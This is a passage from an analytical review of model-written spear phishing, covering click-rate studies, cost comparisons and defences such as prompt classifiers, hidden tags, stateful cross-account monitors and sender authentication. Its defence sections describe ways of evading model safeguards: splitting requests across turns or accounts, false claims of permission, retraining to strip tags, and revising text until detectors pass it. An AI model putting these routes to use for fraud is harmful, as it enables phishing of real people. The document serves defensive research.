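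Eight of the twelve clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's models, while the 33 written by OpenAI's models got none. This is weak evidence that some models write better phishing emails. With 33 emails, zero clicks is consistent with a true click rate of up to about 10%, and the emails also used different stories.

Heiding and Lermen counted every click as a successful compromise, but the link led only to an explanation of the study. Some of those who clicked might have closed a real phishing page without entering anything. The study also had no emails written by people for comparison, so the 11% can't show whether using a model made any difference. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study of email and received several messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

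In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The control email got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated emails from 54%, and model-written emails with human help from 56%. The automated system produced an accurate profile of its target in 88% of cases.

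Both the experts and the automated system clearly did better than the control email. It is much less certain whether they were equally good, because with about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 72%.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of personalised phishing by models, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly trains its staff to recognise phishing, and included all 7,741 employees. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, collected the first five pages it found, wrote a profile of the person, chose a suitable sender and composed an email. It used small open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

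For comparison, a senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person who based it on an earlier training exercise.

The human researcher had the highest click rate, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails (24.2%). The models' personalised emails got 330 clicks, or 10.4% of those delivered. Czybik and colleagues report this rate as 10.0% because they divided by the 3,310 emails sent, although they used delivered emails for the other groups. The generic emails got clicks from 4.1% of recipients when a person wrote them and 3.7% when a model did.

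Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by models almost triples the click rate. However, only employees with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers anticipated this difference between the groups and also sent generic emails to 600 employees who had public information online.

| Public information about the employee | Personalised by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
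|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not possible | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Employees with public information were about twice as likely as the others to click on the generic email written by a model. Their average click rate for that email was 6.8%, so personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 rather than nearly three. This estimate is rough because each generic group with public information had only about 100 people. A larger share of emails to the employees without public information couldn't be delivered, which suggests that this group included more disused accounts and may have clicked less for that reason.

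More information about a person didn't make the emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues found that the models copied fewer specific details from long profiles and strayed further from the person's interests, whereas emails based on short profiles kept to the few facts available. People with a large public presence may also be more wary of unexpected email, although the differences in how people responded to the generic emails were too small to establish this.

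The two studies with human comparisons differ on whether models can match an expert. Heiding and colleagues found equal click rates, while in Czybik and colleagues' study in Braunschweig, the human researcher did more than twice as well as the models. Differences in the models and the participants could explain this. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own computers and saw better profiles in an informal trial with ChatGPT, so a stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap. Their participants had also been warned about phishing a week before the first email.

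Earlier studies don't exactly match either result. Czybik and colleagues describe an experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants, in which emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% and emails people wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. They also cite a study by Weinz and colleagues of 36,699 employees, which found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. At Braunschweig itself, two human-written training emails in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The quality of the writing can't explain all of these differences. The workplace, the story in the email and the recipients' training must account for much of the variation.

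### Why fluent text can still fail

A phishing attack succeeds only if the message reaches the inbox and the recipient opens it, follows the link, and hands over a password or money. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so even a perfectly written message will rarely work if one step nearly always fails.

Researchers often measure only part of this sequence. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, asked participants to rate how suspicious and realistic emails were. One group saw three model-written phishing emails and another saw three real phishing emails, and each group also saw two harmless ones. The study explicitly didn't set out to show again that targeted phishing works. Someone who has been asked to look for signs of deception reads more carefully than someone clearing an inbox. They may notice faults they would normally miss, or praise the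 style of an email they would have deleted as irrelevant.

Click studies come closer to a real attack, but they usually remove an obstacle that attackers face. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their messages through. This may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they exposed it to the attacks. Many real senders have more trouble getting their mail delivered. The bulk-mail operator in the Cisco Talos logs couldn't get Gmail to accept all of their messages, even though they were well written.

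Deceiving someone also doesn't always lead to a loss. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked the link in Heiding and Lermen's study said that real scammers had recently persuaded him to make a payment, but his bank declined it. A study that measured only persuasion would count that scam as a success, although the scammers got no money.

Price may matter more than quality. The human researcher in Braunschweig wrote about nine emails an hour, which would yield about two clicks at a click rate of 24.2%. The automated system produced about 80 emails an hour on one graphics processor, which would yield about eight clicks even at its lower click rate. Each email cost less than three cents and took almost no human work. An adversary with thousands of addresses can therefore gain from using a model even if it writes worse phishing emails than a person does.

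This also affects how much refusals help. A safeguard that fails once in ten attempts hardly slows down someone sending the same generic email to everyone, because they need only one success. But a campaign that sends a different email to each of 3,310 people needs 3,310 successes, so frequent refusals would make it slower and more expensive, and would give the provider many more chances to notice the account. Czybik and colleagues avoided this obstacle by running open-weight models on their own hardware.

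## Which defences can see which routes?

Most published defences against model-written phishing examine the finished message. Chen and colleagues list 18 defences. Fifteen work after the model has written the text and three work at the prompt, with Paladin counted in both groups. The remaining defence deals only with the person who receives the message.

| Approach | Defences | Evidence it uses |
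|---|---|---|
| Textual characteristics | 7 | Vocabulary, punctuation, spelling and style |
| Social engineering | 4 | Signs of persuasion, impersonation and urgency |
| Intent screening | 3 | The request to the model, or a hidden mark that the request sets off |
| Rule compliance | 3 | Sender names, link addresses, and an organisation's policies and procedures |
| Human-centred | 1 | How a particular person responds to phishing |

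The imbalance probably reflects what data researchers can get. Anyone can collect emails, but only a provider has its users' prompts. A defence that examines emails also works wherever the text came from, including a model on a private computer, but by then the adversary already has the message. A check on the prompt can stop the model from writing the message, but only on services that run the check.

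The evasion routes leave traces in different places, so no single kind of evidence covers all of them. The entries below are judgements based on how each route works.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | The provider | Plain requests, most role-play, some disguised formats | Neutral wording, false claims of permission, split requests |
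| A whole conversation | The provider | Requests split over several turns, claims that contradict earlier details | Parts requested in other sessions or from other models |
| An account's history | The provider | Repeated attempts, parts spread over sessions, a cover story reused for weeks | New, stolen or unconnected accounts |
| The finished message | The mail service and the recipient | Fraudulent text from any route, including open-weight models | Messages identical to genuine ones |
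| The sender's identity | The mail service and the recipient | Impersonation of a real organisation | Hijacked accounts, and fraudsters who use invented names |

### Screening the prompt

Researchers need examples of phishing requests to train a filter that recognises them, but criminals rarely publish theirs. In *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), Roy and colleagues had GPT-4 write a prompt that could have produced each of 2,109 reported phishing emails and 2,109 harmless emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 70% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

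The classifier labelled 94% of the test prompts correctly. It caught 93% of the phishing prompts, and 95% of its alerts were correct, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy was similar on prompts written by two other companies' models, at 92% for one and 96% for the other.

These results are hard to interpret because the harmless examples were Enron emails, which are mostly office correspondence, whereas the phishing emails included bank notices, account warnings and job offers. A classifier could score well by separating customer notices from office mail, without learning anything about fraud. The test doesn't show whether the classifier could distinguish a criminal requesting a phishing email from a bank employee requesting a genuine notice.

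*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* took its harmless prompts from the same archive and has the same weakness. Its classifier caught 96% of 175 malicious prompts and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless ones. The researchers also tried three general-purpose safety filters on 1,750 malicious prompts. The filters caught between 0% and 19% of them with their default instructions, and between 84% and 96% with a written policy describing the warning signs of targeted phishing.

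A general filter evidently needs a description of what phishing looks like, but how much the description improves detection is uncertain, because the warning signs in the policy closely matched the elements the researchers used to build the malicious prompts. The detection rates also cover only malicious prompts, so they don't measure how often the filter flags harmless ones.

### A hidden tag in the answer

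An adversary who runs an open-weight model can leave out any prompt filter. In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) propose building the defence into the model before its release. The developer trains the model to add a tag, which is a hidden mark, to its answer when it detects a trigger, which is a sign that the user wants a phishing message. The model still writes the message, but a mail service that knows the tag can recognise the message when it arrives. The tag therefore gives the mail service information about the request that it would normally lack.

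The trigger can be a fixed phrase or the general meaning of the request. The tag can be an invisible character or a slight bias in word choice. To find such a bias, a detector compares the text's probability under the altered model with its probability under the original.

Pang and colleagues report over 90% detection accuracy, but when users asked for phishing text without the trigger phrase, models trained with the simplest method tagged only 0.4% to 14.3% of the messages. Another training method reached 98.8% on one model. However, in the main test the same method had wrongly tagged more than 80% of that model's harmless messages, so the high figure is weak evidence that the model can recognise phishing.

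Adversaries can also retrain the model. Further training on 250 untagged phishing messages reduced detection by more than 30% for the combination of a fixed phrase and an invisible character. Detection fell less for the other combinations, but checking for a bias in word choice took several hundred times as long as looking for a character, because the detector has to run the model.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that people who know about the tags can easily remove them. The scheme therefore depends on secrecy, yet every mail service that uses it has to know what to look for. Mail services also can't use a tag to tell a trainer's simulated phishing from a criminal's message, although they could let a company exempt its own exercises.

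### Reading the whole conversation

A request split over several turns can pass a filter that judges each message alone. Suppose a monitor scores each message by how many times more common it is among phishers than among ordinary users, and raises an alert at 100. A user asks for an account notice (score 2), a deadline (3), a line asking the reader to log in (4) and a signature from a bank's security team (5). None of these messages comes anywhere near 100. A monitor that considers them together can multiply the scores:

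2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120

and raise an alert.

Multiplying treats each message as independent evidence. A bank employee drafting a real notice would probably ask for all four parts too, so 120 is too high a figure for the combined evidence. A monitor that used it anyway would raise many false alarms about bank staff.

Unrelated messages can also make a monitor less accurate, depending on how it combines the messages' scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, which is visible in one message, from decomposition, which spreads the harm across several. It includes a harder test in which every other request is harmless and unrelated. An unrelated request with a neutral score of 1 lowers the average score but leaves the product of the scores unchanged.

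The monitor also has to act before the user has everything they need. Roy and colleagues studied this using conversations that requested phishing websites, which took about nine prompts each. A classifier was 94% accurate on single prompts and 92% to 93% accurate on complete conversations. It reached 96% when it rechecked the conversation so far after each new prompt. Only this last method is practical, because the user already has the page by the end of the conversation. The 96% may be too high, though, because the training prompts and the test conversations came from the same 258 phishing conversations.

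Checking prompts before they are complete seems to cause more false alarms. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also tested a classifier on partial prompts, adding one sentence at a time. The classifier caught 97% of the malicious prompts but flagged 8% of the harmless ones. The test on the 200 complete prompts produced no false alarms, but it used a different classifier, so checking early may not account for the whole difference.

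### Connecting sessions and accounts

If the user in the invented example splits the four requests between two accounts, one account scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the other scores 4 × 5 = 20. The provider has all four messages but has no reason to multiply the two scores unless it knows that both accounts belong to the same user.

Real misuse can take this form. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* gives the example of people who obtained remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Ordinary job applicants make the same requests, so the provider had to compare many users' activity to recognise the fraud.

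Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that makes such comparisons while the service is running (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they form one attack. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

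The researchers hid hacking tasks, each split over several accounts, in a stream of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.72% of the harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the standard one caught 55%, when both wrongly refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations.

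The advantage is modest, and there are many false alarms. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. Harmful conversations would probably make up a far smaller share of a public chatbot's traffic than of this stream.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though Brown and colleagues hadn't designed it for them. Six testers attacked it for two months and tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak across accounts, which gave the monitor several examples to compare. This could help against phishing too, because a criminal who finds a cover story that works has reason to repeat it. But split phishing requests would probably be harder to group than hacking tasks, since many honest businesses ask for similar account notices.

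Comparing requests still can't prove that two accounts belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* describes three accounts that each request one part of a harmful task. The provider's records can be identical whether one person combines the answers or three strangers use them separately. Verifying identities or making new accounts expensive would help, but these measures reduce privacy or exclude people who can't pay or prove who they are.

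### Why most alerts can be wrong

Filters that do well in a laboratory can still be wrong in most of their alerts, because ordinary traffic contains far less phishing than a test set does. Let p be the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of malicious requests that the filter flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

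sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter flags 98% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 98 of the 100 malicious ones and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of its 20,096 alerts, or about 0.5%, are correct.

| Malicious requests | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 98% |
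| 1 in 100 | 2% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% |

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, but the problem persists over a wide range of values. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because a filter that caught every malicious request but kept the 2% false-alarm rate would still be right in only about 0.5% of its alerts. An alert from the invented conversation score of 120 would raise a user's chance of being a phisher from 1 in 10,000 to only 1.2%.

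This problem doesn't show up in tests that are half phishing, such as Roy and colleagues' email test and the test of Mishra and colleagues' filters. Small tests can't rule it out either. A detector that raises no false alarms on 200 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.8%, nearly as high as in the example.

A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 96 of the 98 correct alerts and 400 of the 19,998 false ones, so about 19% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because a genuine bank notice resembles phishing and can trigger both.

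Anthropic blocks questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by screening all exchanges with a classifier that needs little compute and sending suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. If 1 request in 10,000 were malicious and the system caught them all, one alert in five would be right. A phishing filter may not match this, because businesses write to customers about their accounts every day, whereas few people need detailed help with dangerous chemicals at work.

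The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Refusing 20,000 honest requests in order to stop 98 malicious ones would make a model irritating to use. Sending them all to a slower check might delay users only briefly. Having people read them would take a lot of work and expose many private conversations.

### What verification can do for trainers

Flagging security trainers' requests is a different problem, because the filter has recognised the content correctly. If the million requests also include 100 from trainers who openly ask for simulated phishing, a filter with 98% sensitivity would flag 98 of these too. Even if it never flagged anything else by mistake, half of its alerts would concern trainers. A filter that was better at recognising phishing would flag more of the trainers' requests.

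Checking users' identities addresses this directly. If 90 of the trainers' 100 requests came from verified accounts that the filter let through, only about 10 alerts would be about trainers, compared with 98 about criminals. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security professionals work this way, though Anthropic's may not cover phishing simulation.

Independent researchers and small firms may find it hard to prove their credentials for verification, and some people will not want to give an AI company their identity documents. Stolen verified accounts would be especially useful to criminals, so the provider still has to monitor verified users. Verification also doesn't help the bank employee whose ordinary notice sets off the filter, since that person isn't a security professional and has no reason to apply.

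### Detecting the finished message

Once a message leaves the model, a mail service has to judge it without the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on collections of human-written and model-written text. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

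Here TP is the number of phishing messages caught, TN the number of harmless messages passed, FP the number of harmless messages flagged and FN the number of phishing messages missed. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Unlike simple accuracy, the coefficient is low for a detector that puts nearly everything in the larger category.

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the model-written text than on the human-written text. The detector that did best on human-written text fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and the only one that scored higher on model-written text rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

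This doesn't prove that model-written phishing is harder to detect. The human-written and model-written messages came from different datasets, so they may have differed in subject, age and the kind of harmless mail included for comparison. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need human and model versions of the same messages. At least three of the detectors also performed poorly on human-written text, scoring below 0.15. Roy and colleagues had trained another of the detectors to recognise prompts rather than finished emails.

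In more tightly controlled parts of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages. The choice of method significantly changed which messages the detectors caught. The researchers also varied the model that wrote the text while keeping the prompts and procedure fixed. This changed every detector's detection rate, but not always in the same direction. One detector caught 7.4% of one model's messages, while another caught 87.8% of them. A company that has tested its filter on phishing from one model therefore knows little about how the filter will handle phishing from another.

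Persuasive language is little help in detecting phishing written by models. In model-written text, only two of 21 pairs of persuasion principles still scored higher in phishing than in harmless messages. Chen and colleagues suggest building detectors around what the sender wants the reader to do, since rewriting can change a message's style without changing the request.

Some of the 18 defences try to detect whether a model wrote the text, not whether the text is phishing. Even a perfectly accurate detector of this kind would flag customer notices that an honest company wrote with a model, and would miss phishing that a criminal wrote without one.

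Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models as defenders and revise a message until a detector passes it. Models also make it easy to send every recipient a different email, which weakens filters that look for copies of known phishing. These arguments apply mainly to filters that analyse the text. Commercial mail services can also examine links, sending volume and the sender's past behaviour, all of which Chen and colleagues' benchmark left out.

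### Checking who sent it

Since a fraudulent notice can match a real one word for word, Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic authentication of senders. A bank would sign its messages with a secret key, and the recipient's mail service would check the signature against the bank's public record. A criminal could copy the bank's wording but not its signature. The check works whether the criminal used a jailbreak, split the request or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

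Mail services already check signatures that link a message to a web domain, and the bulk-mail operator in the Cisco Talos logs had trouble with this check. The signature shows which domain sent the message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A criminal can register a domain with a similar name and send messages with valid signatures from it. Heiding and Lermen therefore propose digital identity systems that let recipients verify the claimed sender, possibly as an optional feature of email and messaging services.

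If authentication is optional, many honest messages will lack it, so recipients will have little reason to distrust a message without it. Authentication also fails when a criminal takes over a real account, because its messages pass the check. It offers little protection against romance fraud, in which the scammer invents a person instead of impersonating a known organisation. A universal identity system could solve part of that problem, but would make it harder to write anonymously for good reasons, such as reporting wrongdoing.

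Heiding and Lermen also propose identity checks for anyone who buys a domain name. These checks would make phishing sites more expensive to set up and give investigators a name to start from. Criminals could still use stolen documents, break into existing websites or buy from sellers in countries without such a law. Honest buyers would have to hand over personal information that the seller might fail to protect.

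### Mandatory monitoring and liability

Providers decide for themselves how closely to watch for misuse. Heiding and Lermen think these voluntary efforts are inconsistent and want governments to consider requiring AI companies to monitor for threats and disrupt them. They also suggest that companies could be liable in civil court for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. Liability would let victims recover money and give companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards before harm occurs.

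The case for liability is that a model's provider usually doesn't bear the cost when the model helps a scammer. A provider that spends more on safeguards also risks losing customers to one that refuses fewer requests. Liability would reduce that disadvantage if it applied to every provider.

Proving that an AI company caused a loss could be difficult. A phishing email doesn't normally carry a record of which model wrote it, and the criminal might have obtained similar text elsewhere. Even if the source were known, a court would have to separate the model's contribution to the fraud from those of the mail service, the domain seller and the bank that made the payment.

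The law would also need to define "inadequate". If companies were liable whenever a model wrote a message that someone later used for fraud, their safest response would be to refuse many ordinary business letters. A narrower rule could require reasonable precautions, such as refusing openly malicious requests and acting on repeated abuse. Companies would then not be liable for honest mistakes about neutrally worded requests, but many victims would go without compensation.

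Compulsory monitoring raises privacy objections because it requires companies to examine the conversations of a great many innocent users. The base-rate problem makes this worse, since staff would have to review many false alerts or let software decide whose account to close. Large companies could also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Neither proposal fits open-weight models well. Their developers can't monitor copies running on other people's computers, and making developers liable for every later use could discourage them from releasing models at all. Exempting open-weight models would leave criminals an obvious alternative. Models that people have already downloaded would remain available under either rule.

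Liability without a duty to monitor could encourage providers to keep poor records. A provider that stores detailed account histories can detect more abuse, but it also creates evidence that a victim's lawyer could use against it. A law could reduce this incentive by requiring minimum record-keeping and treating a prompt response to abuse as a legal defence, though providers would then keep users' conversations for longer.
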